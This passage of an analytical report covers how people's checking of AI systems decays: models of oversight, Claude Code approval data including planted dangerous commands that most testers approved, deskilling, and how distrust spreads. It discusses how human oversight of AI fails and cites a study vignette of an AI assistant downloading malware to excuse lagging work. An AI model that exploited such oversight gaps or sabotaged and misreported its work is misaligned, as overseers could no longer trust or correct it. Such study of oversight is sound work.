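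These incentives can produce cycles. In one set of simulations with the low penalty, Bashir and colleagues found that developers became safe and stayed safe when the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 0.5, users relaxed, some developers turned unsafe, and users became vigilant again. At a cost of 1, checking never recovered, unsafe developers took over, and users abandoned the technology.

If the penalty for an unsafe system is larger than the cost of safety, developers prefer to make safe systems even if no user ever checks, and in the model everyone ends up using safe systems. Bashir and colleagues conclude that a good outcome needs both meaningful penalties and checks that users can afford. But their model applies the penalty whenever anyone uses an unsafe system, even if nobody has noticed that it is unsafe. Real regulators have to find out that a system is unsafe, often from users.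 If users stop checking because of the penalties and enforcement later weakens, nobody may be in a position to notice unsafe systems.

The researchers also acknowledge that both models assume everyone is equally good at checking and equally likely to meet everyone else, and that Perret and colleagues fixed the threshold and the rate of later checks, when evolution might have favoured different ones. Another problem is that a check in these models always reveals the truth, and people who have not checked for years can still check as well as before. The developers in the models also choose to make unsafe systems, whereas most AI errors are accidents.

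### Approvals and interruptions in real use

Coding agents, which write code and run commands on a user's computer, provide the best data on how checking changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of the company's agent, Claude Code. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in over 40 percent.

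Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Once they switch off approvals, they can no longer refuse a bad step when asked to approve it, so they have to watch the work and step in.

This may be right, but a rise in interruptions doesn't prove that people catch as many errors as before. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32 percent of the time to correct the agent or provide missing technical context, 17 percent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because they had enough help to carry on alone. The comparison is also between different users. The study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by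 its publication in February must have averaged about five a day. Such people may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

People supervise complex work less closely. In a separate sample of individual actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 87 percent of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones. The company suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex work. Yet complex work may need the most supervision, because its errors are probably also harder to spot afterwards.

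Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test of approvals. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The share who refused was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

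This fits the trap, since every harmless request gives people another reason to stop reading. But 83 percent of testers missed the command even early on, so repetition cannot be the main reason for the failures. The testers were also in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. People who click through requests quickly may have reached 50 sooner, which would make long sessions look worse than they are. Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

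In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. The planted commands are much better evidence. People reject far more of the plans that Claude Code presents, 39 percent, though they may reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted rather than because they found an error. Still, people seem to review a single important decision more carefully than a long series of small ones.

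Perret and colleagues describe a study that found a similar decline among people playing a repeated investment game, in which they could check how their partner had behaved. Players checked less when it cost money, and less in later rounds than in earlier ones.

### Efficient delegation and lost oversight

Checking less is often sensible. Suppose a check takes two minutes and finds 80 percent of errors, and each error that slips through costs an hour. Checking is worthwhile if the error rate is above

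2 / (0.8 × 60) = 4.2 percent

A user who has established that a system is wrong 2 percent of the time should stop checking every output if catching the remaining errors would take more time than it saved. At Anthropic, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while employees' interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. If the work improved that much, the employees had good reason to intervene less.

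This calculation leaves out that checks, as well as catching errors, give users evidence about the error rate, which they need to decide whether to keep checking. If the rate later rises from 2 to 10 percent because of an update or a new kind of task, people who have stopped checking completely will still assume it is 2 percent. People go from delegating work to losing oversight of it when they can no longer detect a change that would make them want to check again.

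An agent can also pause and ask for guidance, and Claude Code does this more often than users interrupt it. These pauses help when an agent is unsure of its instructions, but an agent that is confident and wrong has no reason to stop. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

### Losing the ability to check

In the models above, checking is a choice. But after long reliance on a system, people who choose to check may find they have become worse at it.

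The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four centres in Poland in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI to help find polyps. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. Without it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards.

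A drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but AI may not have caused it. The study had no comparison centres that never introduced AI, and it compared different patients in the two periods. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies in total during the later period, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but become less attentive because they were used to having help. Attention might return within days of removing the AI, while lost skill would take longer to recover. Three months of data are not enough to distinguish these explanations or show how long the drop lasted.

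Ibrahim and colleagues argue that deskilling can distort trust, because people who lose the ability to solve problems on their own also become worse at judging how far to trust a system. This is harder to reverse than a mistaken belief. In the example of the two-minute check, if a reviewer's chance of spotting an error falls from 80 to 40 percent, the error rate above which a check is worthwhile doubles, from 4.2 to 8.3 percent. If the system is wrong 6 percent of the time, checking every output is worthwhile for a skilled reviewer but not for a deskilled one. Telling the deskilled reviewer the true error rate would not change this. The organisation has to restore the skill first, and in the meantime its reviewers have little reason to do the checks that would give them practice.

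Organisations can lose the ability to check even if no individual becomes less skilled. Experienced reviewers retire or move to other work, and managers may see no need to replace them if the system appears to be doing well. The remaining staff may stop keeping the records that would let them compare the system's decisions with their own. To start checking again, a hospital would need to find people who could do the work unaided, give them time for it, and decide who had the authority to overrule the system. Hiring becomes harder if other hospitals have relied on the same system and let the same skills decline. The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence for the drop in unaided detection, and Ibrahim and colleagues' warning about medical departments is only a prediction.

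An organisation can usually reverse these losses with enough time and money, but it may not be able to check again until months or years after it discovers that it needs to.

### Whether a small early failure protects oversight

If early success leads people to stop checking, an early failure might prevent that. The failure would have to be visible, small enough not to drive users away, and typical of the errors the system will keep making. If the developer says it has fixed the fault, users may reasonably check less.

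The effect of an early error could be short-lived. Under the rule at the start of this section, reviewers stop after 20 correct outputs in a row. A reviewer who sees an error in the first output will make about 37 checks on average before stopping, compared with 20 for one who sees no errors. That delay is useful, but every reviewer eventually sees 20 correct outputs in a row and stops.

Similarly, in Perret and colleagues' model, a player using the trust-based strategy waits two extra rounds before checking less if the partner defects once at the very beginning and cooperates from then on. If the player is already checking less and a random check reveals a defection, the player goes back to checking constantly for the rest of the game. The researchers did not test the effect of early failures, but their definition of the strategy implies that a later failure does more to keep oversight in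 place, provided somebody finds it. They also note that real people can regain lost trust, in which case the constant checking would end sooner.

In the most relevant experiment, Chen had AI agents play a series of eleven escape-room games. A teammate's failure in the first game led agents running on two language models to check more afterwards, but not agents running on a third. Eleven games are too few to show that the extra checking would last.

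The evidence from people is less direct. Many participants in Freel and colleagues' image classification experiment forgave an early error but said in comments that they still wanted a human to review the AI's decisions. This suggests that people can regain trust without giving up oversight, but nobody tested whether the participants would have carried out the reviews. In the betting game, five confident errors made people cautious for the rest of the session, while a single one had no clear effect. A small failure may therefore not be enough to keep people checking the AI, and one large enough to do so may put them off using it altogether.

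A proper test would show half of the new reviewers a harmless error in their first week, then compare how many planted errors each half caught six months later. Until someone runs this test, the protective effect of an early error is a reasonable hypothesis with some support from AI agents. Relying on it would be unwise because an organisation cannot choose when a new system will fail or how much harm the failure will do.

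### Checks that do not depend on trust

An organisation can set a minimum rate of checks and keep to it however well the system seems to be doing. If reviewers can lower the rate as their trust grows, they will again miss the errors that would show them they trust it too much. They should check a random sample of outputs, because reviewers who choose for themselves will tend to pick outputs that look suspicious and miss errors that look convincing. Random selection also makes it harder for a system to behave well only when it is being checked.

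A low rate catches few errors. If reviewers check 5 percent of outputs and the system is wrong 1 percent of the time, the chance that any given output is both wrong and checked is

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

Perfect checks would therefore catch one error per 2,000 outputs on average. There is a 37 percent chance of catching none in the first 2,000, and it takes about 6,000 to be 95 percent sure of catching at least one. If reviewers noticed only 13.6 percent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, they would catch one per 14,700 outputs. An organisation that produces 1,000 outputs a day would still usually catch an error within weeks. One that produces ten a week would wait almost four years on average to catch its first error, even with perfect checks, so it should check a much larger share.

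Checking a random 5 percent of outputs lets 95 percent of errors through, so it is better for measuring a system's error rate than for stopping its errors. If reviewers find no errors in 100 random outputs, and their checks never miss one, they can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3 percent. If the rate then jumps to 10 percent, they will find an error about once every 200 outputs the system produces and can start checking everything. Where one error could do serious harm, someone has to check every output before anyone acts on it.

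Simulations by Bashir and colleagues give some theoretical support for keeping a few checks going. The simulated users and developers learned by trial and error, normally trying a random strategy 1 percent of the time. At that rate, developers turned unsafe when a check cost 2. When the rate was 10 percent, 56 percent of developers were still safe at that cost. The researchers attribute this result to several user strategies surviving side by side, including some that involve checking.

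An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors. Otherwise, when they find no errors, it cannot tell whether the system made none or the reviewers missed them. Anthropic, for example, showed reviewers requests to run dangerous commands. It had changed only the text of the requests, so approving one ran nothing dangerous. Small tests give only rough estimates. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests. Afterwards, the organisation should tell reviewers which errors it planted, so that they do not blame the system for them and trust it too little.

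Practicing without the system could preserve the skill needed to check it. The results from Poland suggest that this may not be enough, because the doctors were still performing many colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. Practice may work better if people find out what they missed. For example, a doctor could record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and a colleague could review the cases where the two differ. This takes more time than accepting the AI's answer, but reviewing the disagreements can show whether the doctor or the AI is getting worse.

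## How distrust and unchecked use spread through a population

People who use an AI system at work can usually see some of what their colleagues do with it. If most of the office pastes its answers straight into reports, checking them may seem fussy, and if everyone else has given up on the system, trying it again may seem eccentric. A few people's early experiences could therefore influence what a whole profession does. How far this influence spreads depends partly on whether people see others' results, hear their opinions, or only see what they do.

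### One equation with two stable outcomes

Ahana Biswas, who simulated users learning about an AI by checking its answers, also analysed a simpler model of a whole population. Each person either uses the AI's answers unchecked or takes care, and *u* is the share who use them unchecked. That share stays constant when

*u* = σ(θ(*su* − *c*))

Social proof, *s*, is how much more attractive unchecked use becomes if everyone else does it. The advantage of care, *c*, is how much better taking care looks to someone who sees nobody using the AI unchecked. The net appeal of not checking is therefore *su* − *c*. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), converts that appeal into a share between 0 and 1, which is one half when the two options look equally good. The decisiveness of choice, θ, is how consistently people pick the option that looks better. At θ = 10, an option that looks better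 by 0.1 attracts 73 percent of people, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

In this mean-field model, each person responds to the average behaviour of the population, not to particular neighbours. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, showed that such a population can have several equilibria once social influence passes a threshold, which here is θ*s* = 4. The logistic function's slope is never more than 1/4, so an extra percentage point of unchecked use can prompt at most θ*s*/4 of a point more. If θ*s* is below 4, each response is smaller than the change that caused it, and the population always settles at the same share. If θ*s* is above 4, a response can be larger than the change that caused it.

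Two stable outcomes also require *c* to lie within a set interval, because if care is attractive enough everyone ends up careful, and if it is unattractive enough almost nobody does. The ends of the interval come from the two shares at which a small change exactly reproduces itself:

*u*± = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4/(θ*s*)))

*c*± = *su*± − (1/θ) ln(*u*± / (1 − *u*±))

With θ = 10 and *s* = 0.6, θ*s* is 6. The two shares are 21 and 79 percent, and the interval runs from about 0.258 to 0.342.

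At *c* = 0.3, the equation has solutions at about 7, 50 and 93 percent, and the middle one is unstable. If 45 percent of people use the AI unchecked in one round, the formula gives 43 percent in the next, then 39, 34 and 28, and the share eventually settles near 7. If the share starts at 55 percent, it rises to 57, 61, 66 and 72 before settling near 93.

Two hospitals could therefore buy the same AI system for similar staff and end up with opposite habits. One has an embarrassing failure in the first week, which leaves slightly fewer than half of its doctors using the system unchecked. The other has a smooth start, and slightly more than half of its doctors use the system unchecked. In the model, that small difference lasts. The first hospital doesn't necessarily have good oversight, because "taking care" includes working without the AI as well as checking it.

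The same two outcomes produce hysteresis. The table shows where the population settles for different values of *c*, with θ = 10 and *s* = 0.6.

| Advantage of care (*c*) | Final unchecked use if nobody does it at first | Final unchecked use if everybody does it at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.27 | 12% | 95% |
| 0.30 | 7% | 93% |
| 0.33 | 5% | 88% |
| 0.35 | 4% | 4% |

Suppose a careful population starts at *c* = 0.30, and a busy period makes checking more burdensome, lowering *c* to 0.25. Unchecked use rises from 7 to 96 percent. When the busy period ends and *c* returns to 0.30, unchecked use falls only to 93 percent. Widespread checking returns only if *c* rises above 0.342.

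### Why the simulation found no hysteresis

Biswas looked for this pattern in her simulation of 400 learning users. The users differed in ability and in skill at checking, and they had the three options described in the previous section. She ran it from a low-trust start and a high-trust start at each strength of social proof. Both starts led to the same outcome every time, even when she raised θ from 10 to 30. As social proof increased from 0 to 0.6, the share of choices that involved verification fell smoothly from 29 percent to 0.2 percent.

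She gives several reasons. The simulated people tip at different points, so a change that sways some of them leaves others unmoved. This reduces social influence to a fraction of its strength. If that fraction is 0.6, θ*s* has to exceed 4/0.6, or about 6.7, before two outcomes are possible. Chance also makes a finite population's behaviour fluctuate. Finally, *c* changes during the simulation with the task and with people's trust, which keeps the population outside the interval.

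The last reason may explain most of the result. Biswas measured overreliance by scoring each unchecked answer 1 if it was wrong, 0.5 if it was partly right and 0 if it was right, then averaging over all choices. Without social proof, the average was 0.30, so at least 30 percent of choices were unchecked use. In the simple equation with θ = 10, that share implies that *c* is at most 0.085, far below the 0.258 at which a second outcome appears. Raising θ to 30 widens the range of *c* that allows a second outcome, but the range still begins at about 0.128. The comparison is rough because the simulation has three options and varied people, but it suggests that checking was too unattractive in these runs for a careful majority to last. A population of equally varied people with stronger reasons to check might have shown hysteresis.

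The null result matters for the question of early failures because it shows that θ*s* above 4 is not enough to make the outcome depend on where people began, and that social proof can eliminate checking even without that dependence. Biswas expects real overreliance to build up gradually too, which would make it harder to notice than a sudden collapse.

### Shared results and visible habits

When the simulated people learned from one another's results, their trust became more similar, but their overreliance on the AI did not increase. Biswas compared a network with random connections to one with a few well-connected hubs. She also varied whether people could tell that two reports came from the same source, since otherwise they might count a hub's experience several times. Overreliance was 0.30 or 0.31 in all four combinations. When she added social proof, it rose to about 0.51 in all four.

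Sharing results leaves average trust unchanged because everyone uses the same AI for the same kinds of task. Suppose three colleagues have trust levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and each moves halfway towards the group's average. Their levels become 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65, which are closer together but still average 0.5.

This holds only if reports of success and failure get equal attention. In many workplaces they probably don't. If people mostly discuss failures, talking to colleagues makes everyone too pessimistic. If errors go unnoticed, people will mostly share apparent successes, and everyone becomes too optimistic.

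Well-connected people ("hubs") matter more when colleagues share opinions rather than results. In Biswas's simulations of this case, average trust settled at 0.530 if hubs were as trusting as everyone else. It rose to 0.549 if hubs started out trusting and fell to 0.455 if they started out wary. Wary hubs also reduced overreliance from 0.299 to 0.272. An early failure could therefore affect a department more if it happens to a respected senior colleague than if it happens to a newcomer.

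Distrust can also spread when people see others treated unfairly. In Balepur and colleagues' simulation of public services, a person's trust depends partly on how fairly the organisation treats their neighbours, and their chance of accepting a service equals their level of trust. People with many neighbours were more likely to lose trust because they were more likely to see someone treated unfairly.

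In that simulation, refusals can also cause further distrust. People who refuse a service do not update their record of what they have gained, so they miss any improvement, and their neighbours see the resulting gap in gains. If four people in a neighbourhood of five receive equally good services and the fifth has refused everything and gained nothing, the fairness score drops from 1 to 0.8, even if the organisation offered all five the same. The four satisfied people may then trust the organisation less, and some may start to refuse too.

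Biswas tested three changes that might restore checking, with social proof set at 0.3, a poor AI and hard tasks. "Regret" in the table is the average value people lost by not choosing the best option given the AI's true quality.

| Condition | Choices involving verification | Overreliance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked use visible, no other change | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Checking made cheaper | 12% | not reported | 0.24 |
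| Social proof reduced to 60% of its strength | 17% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Checking made visible | 100% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Making checking easier helped least because people still saw others skipping it. Making checking visible reversed the cascade because each person who checked made checking more attractive to the rest. But the effect of visibility was set high in this test. Seeing everyone check added 1.0 to the appeal of checking, as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, while seeing everyone skip it added only 0.3 to the appeal of unchecked use. Biswas reports that a weaker setting brought only partial recovery. A label showing that a colleague has verified an answer would probably have a much smaller effect than the one in the table, though it might still be worth having.

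### Decisions that hide their reasons

In Biswas's model, social proof works like a taste for doing what others do. People can also copy others purely for information, since other people's decisions may reflect something they know. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews three decades of research on this. It defines an information cascade as a situation in which people, having observed others, make the same choice whatever their own private information suggests. From then on their choices carry no new information, and learning can stop completely.

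A made-up example shows how two early failures could turn a whole industry against a good system. Companies decide one after another whether to adopt an AI system that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each runs a private trial, which gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, and sees what earlier companies decided but not their trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company follows its own trial.

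Suppose the system is good but the first two companies' trials go badly, so both reject it. The third company's trial goes well. It can infer two bad trials from the earlier rejections, which outweigh its single good one, so it rejects the system too. The fourth company learns nothing from that rejection, because the third would have rejected the system however its trial went. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also rejects the system, as does every company after it.

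The chance that the first two trials both go badly is 0.3², or 9 percent, and the chance that both go well is 0.7², or 49 percent. If they disagree, the evidence is balanced again and the next two companies are in the same position as the first two. The chance that the industry ends up rejecting a good system is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 15.5 percent

This would be much less likely if companies published their trial results. After 21 published trials, the majority result would be right 97 percent of the time, and the evidence would keep improving.

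A cascade is also fragile because it rests on little evidence. In the example, everyone's behaviour depends on two bad trials, however many companies have followed. If someone published a single successful trial, the next company with a good trial of its own would have two good trials to weigh against the two bad ones, and would adopt the system. Such a cascade can last indefinitely if nothing new becomes public, but regular published evaluations would end it. AI developers also release new versions often enough to give people a reason to look again.

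An employee who sees that nobody checks a system's answers may infer that colleagues checked them at first and found the system reliable. If those colleagues inferred the same about one another, the whole office could be relying on checks by the first two people.

### When one system's failure counts against another

A system may start with a poor reputation because another company's system failed. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, on how far people generalise from such failures. In the first, people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had been cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half that a person had. The first group then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, and the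 second group rated a person doing that job. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. There were similar gaps in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

They attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. People rated algorithms as more similar to one another than human officials are, by 5.60 to 4.46 on a seven-point scale. In another experiment, the gap between algorithm and human shrank from 0.89 points in the usual version to 0.19 when participants read that the systems in use differed widely. A general dislike of algorithms would have produced a gap in both versions. The gap also disappeared when a human kept oversight of the algorithm. This gives governments a reason to advertise human oversight, though the reassurance is only justified if the overseers catch errors.

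The main comparisons had no group that rated algorithms without first reading about a failure, so they show that people expect more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person, but not how much the first failure changed their expectations. People gave their ratings within minutes of reading the article, so the experiments cannot show how long the effect lasts.

It is sometimes reasonable to generalise from one AI system's failure to other systems. If two chatbots run on the same underlying language model, a failure in one is good evidence about the other. But Longoni and colleagues note that government agencies buy systems from different suppliers or build their own, so a failure in one state may be weak evidence about systems in another.

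These expectations may keep people away from systems they have never tried. In one of the experiments, parents read about a failure in another state, then rated how unlikely they were to apply for family benefits. The average rating was 3.97 out of 7 when an algorithm would calculate the benefits and 2.93 when a person would. People who stay away for this reason have even less evidence than those who quit after one bad experience, because they have never seen the system work.

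One AI's misconduct may also make people think worse of others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had people read about an office assistant who deliberately downloaded malware to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. When the assistant was an unnamed chatbot or human, readers thought worse of chatbot assistants or human assistants in general, and the two effects did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, the assistant had a name and readers judged all AIs or all humans. They thought worse of AIs in general after the AI's misconduct, but not of humans in general after the human's. Both experiments measured moral judgments, not views of performance. Most people already have a view of humans in general, so the contrast may reflect how settled that view is as much as anything about AI.

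AI agents can also generalise distrust from one teammate to others. In the escape-room experiments in *Trust Between AI Agents*, when one teammate failed, agents running on two of the Claude models checked their other teammates more as well. One unreliable agent could therefore make a whole multi-agent system slower and more expensive to run.

The best evidence on how large such a spillover can be comes from the car industry. In 2015 Volkswagen was found to have fitted diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues estimated that the scandal lowered US consumers' valuation of other German carmakers' cars by an average of $2,057, and that those companies' annual US sales were 34.6 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that these carmakers won some customers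 who had left Volkswagen, but not enough to make up for the damage to their own reputations.

Some of that reaction could have come from a sensible inference that other German companies had cheated too. Insurance Journal's *How VW Emissions Scandal Hurt Other German Car Makers’ Reputations and Profits* (2019) reports that Google searches about cheating by those companies did not jump, yet positive sentiment towards them fell by 3.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the companies suffered by association rather than from suspicion of cheating. The search data do not settle this, since buyers could have suspected the companies without looking anything up.

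Spillovers allow one developer's careless launch to lower people's trust in a careful developer's AI system. They also weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, because its competitors bear some of the harm from its failures. But a spillover determines only people's initial trust in the careful developer's system, and whether that trust stays low depends on whether they go on to use the system.

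### Public trust and controversy

Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, model a slower process, in which public trust in government AI and controversy about it affect each other. Their first equation gives each person's trust at the next step:

*T*(*t*+1) = *AWT*(*t*) + (*I* − *A*)*T*₁ + *BS*(*t*)

*T* lists each person's trust on a scale from 0 to 2, and *S* lists how much controversy each person perceives. *W* records who listens to whom, *A* records how easily each person is swayed, and *I* is the identity matrix. *T*₁ is each person's underlying level of trust, which pulls them back more strongly if they are harder to sway. *B* is how strongly each person reacts to controversy, and it is negative because controversy reduces trust.

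The second equation gives the amount of controversy:

*S*(*t*+1) = μ + Σ γ^(*t*−*i*) (α*T*(*i*) + β*S*(*i*)), summed over all steps *i* from 0 to *t*

Some controversy, μ, arises at every step regardless of what came before. The rest comes from past trust, weighted by α, and past controversy, weighted by β. The memory factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older events count for less.

A shock, such as a scandal, briefly raises *S*. Its effects die out if the spectral radius of *J*, a matrix built from *A*, *W*, *B*, α, β and γ, is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which the effects are eventually multiplied at each step. When trust and controversy affect each other only weakly, and memory of controversy outlasts social influence, this factor is close to γ + β. With Lai and colleagues' baseline values, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, it is about 0.9, so roughly 35 percent of the effect remains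 after ten steps and about half a percent after fifty. If γ + β were 0.99, about 60 percent would remain after fifty steps, and if it were above roughly 1, the effect would grow.

A shock changes the current levels of trust and controversy but not the matrix, so even a large one cannot make a stable system unstable. Only a structural change can do that, such as news media dwelling on each controversy for longer. The level of trust does not enter the matrix either, so high trust is no protection. Trust that starts high can still recover slowly or not at all. Low trust can be stable, with the public remaining sceptical and each new scandal soon forgotten. Lai and colleagues stress that such stability is not a sign of fairness. Trust may return quickly because the government fixed the problem, or because people who were harmed gave up complaining.

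In this model, an early scandal has no permanent effect in a stable system. In an unstable one, any later disturbance would grow just as the scandal did, so being early gives the scandal no special importance. The exception is a scandal that lowers people's underlying trust, *T*₁, and therefore the level to which trust returns. When everyone is alike and controversy has little effect, long-run trust equals *T*₁, so lowering *T*₁ by 0.2 lowers long-run trust by 0.2. This drop is permanent because underlying trust is assumed never to change again.

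The model's conclusions also depend on other simplifications. The model holds fixed who influences whom, the rate of spontaneous controversy and all the coefficients. Its equations are linear, which rules out two stable levels of trust, so it cannot test for hysteresis. In a simulation of ten people split into two groups that seldom listened to each other, the groups settled at different levels of trust, but the boundary between recovery and growth hardly moved. Lai and colleagues show that this holds only when memory of past controversy dominates the system.

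The most questionable assumption is that α is positive, meaning that higher trust leads to more controversy. The argument for it is that trusted systems attract more attention, and that people react more strongly when something they trusted fails. But a distrustful public may look harder for faults and believe more accusations, which would make α negative. Lai and colleagues call the positive sign a modelling choice rather than an empirical claim.

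The choice can decide whether trust recovers. If α is positive, a scandal lowers trust, and lower trust then calms the controversy. If α is negative, lower trust inflames it. Suppose everyone is alike, with susceptibility *a* = 0.65, reactivity *b* = −0.05 and γ + β = 0.95. The factor λ is then the larger solution, in absolute size, of

(*a* − λ)(γ + β − λ) = α*b*

A shock fades quickly when α = 0.4 (λ = 0.85) but slowly grows when α = −0.4 (λ = 1.006). These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the model cannot predict recovery from a scandal until someone has measured the sign of α.

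### What permanent dependence would require

Early events can fix a population's habits through social proof only if two conditions hold. People must respond strongly enough to what others do, relative to how much they differ from one another, and the advantage of care, *c*, must stay within the interval that allows two outcomes. The second condition is hard to meet over several years, because an easier way to check, a new legal penalty for unchecked errors or a much better AI could each move *c* outside the interval. The population would then move to the same outcome whatever its history.

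Even inside the interval, the two outcomes are permanent only in an infinitely large population. In a finite one, everybody has some chance of choosing either option, so, again by Page's argument from the Ergodic Theorem, enough people will eventually happen to change at once to move the group across the middle. A team of five might switch by chance fairly soon, but the wait grows steeply with group size, and for a profession of thousands it could easily outlast the technology. Hysteresis in large groups would therefore be permanent in practice if the conditions for it held.

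Unlike social proof, a cascade requires that no one publishes results that could outweigh the early decisions. This makes a cascade easier to prevent, since one credible evaluation might be enough. A bad start would be harder to undo if the two combined. If people avoid a system both because they think it is bad and because nobody else uses it, good evidence removes only the first reason.

Nobody has fitted these models of AI use to data on trust in AI over several years. Lai and colleagues say theirs must be calibrated before it can be used to predict anything. The time steps in their equations do not correspond to a particular number of days or months. The spillover experiments involve single ratings, and the Volkswagen estimates concern cars rather than AI.

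To fit such a model, Biswas suggests recording how often people check each task, how this changes with what they see colleagues do, how much effort a check takes and what it achieves, and how trust changes after checked and unchecked answers. The main difficulty is that members of a team may behave alike because they share a manager and a workload, not because they influence one another. Researchers could separate these causes from social influence by randomly varying which employees can see their colleagues' checks. Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, developed a method for estimating models of social influence that may have more than one stable outcome. With several years of records from many similar workplaces, researchers could use this method to test whether offices that began with different habits still differ or have slowly become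 alike.

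## What followed public failures of earlier technologies and of AI systems

Most experiments on trust last less than an hour, while the histories of nuclear power, aviation and genetically modified food cover decades after public failures. These histories show which losses of trust faded, but less clearly why, because no one can observe what would have happened in the same country without the failure. In some cases, the decline that people blame on an accident had begun before it.

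### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, and health studies found no clear harm to people living nearby. US utilities then ordered no new reactors until 2008.

Reactor orders had collapsed years before the accident, so the accident alone does not explain this gap. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast, interest rates were high, and reactors were becoming slower and more expensive to build. Even without the accident, utilities would probably have ordered few reactors in the 1980s.

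The accident did make it harder to finish the reactors already under construction. Regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and then required changes to half-built plants, while interest on the loans accumulated. They also began to require detailed evacuation plans, which normally depended on help from local governments. Officials on Long Island refused to take part in a plan for the Shoreham plant, so the new rule gave the plant's opponents something close to a veto. Shoreham cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially.

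Existing reactors improved over the same period. The industry founded its own inspection body in 1979, and US reactors' output rose from less than 60 percent of their maximum in 1980 to about 90 percent in the early 2000s. The improvement helped keep old reactors open but did not bring new orders, partly because gas-fired plants were cheaper to build.

By the time construction resumed, few American companies or workers had ever built a reactor. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion against an original estimate of about $14 billion. Lost skill was only one reason for the delays and extra cost. The design was also new to the US, and the builders started before finishing the detailed plans. But South Korea, which kept building similar reactors without a long break, avoided most of the rise in costs. Lost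 skill takes years to rebuild, even if the public changes its mind. A hospital department with nobody left who can check an AI's diagnoses has suffered a similar loss.

The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 was far worse than the accident at Three Mile Island. It killed about 30 people within months and contaminated land in several countries. Soviet officials admitted it two days later, only after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power plant. Italians voted against nuclear power the following year, and Italy had closed all its plants by 1990. France had little coal or gas and dozens of reactors finished or under construction, and it kept getting most of its electricity from nuclear power. Ukraine, where the accident happened, ran other reactors at Chernobyl until 2000 and still got about half its electricity from nuclear power in 2021. These different responses to the same accident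 probably depended more on the countries' alternatives for generating electricity and what they had already built than on the accident's severity.

Japan's nuclear industry is the clearest case of slow recovery. The country had 54 reactors when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, and by September 2013 none of them was running. To restart them, operators had to meet stricter standards under a new regulator and win the consent of local politicians. The first reactor restarted in 2015, and 14 had restarted by the end of 2024.

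IPS Journal attributes Germany's permanent closure of its reactors to widespread public opposition after Fukushima. That opposition contributed, but Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002. The government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident, so its 2011 decision largely restored the earlier policy. Germany still closed its last three reactors in April 2023, during an energy crisis, although most Germans told pollsters that closing them was a mistake.

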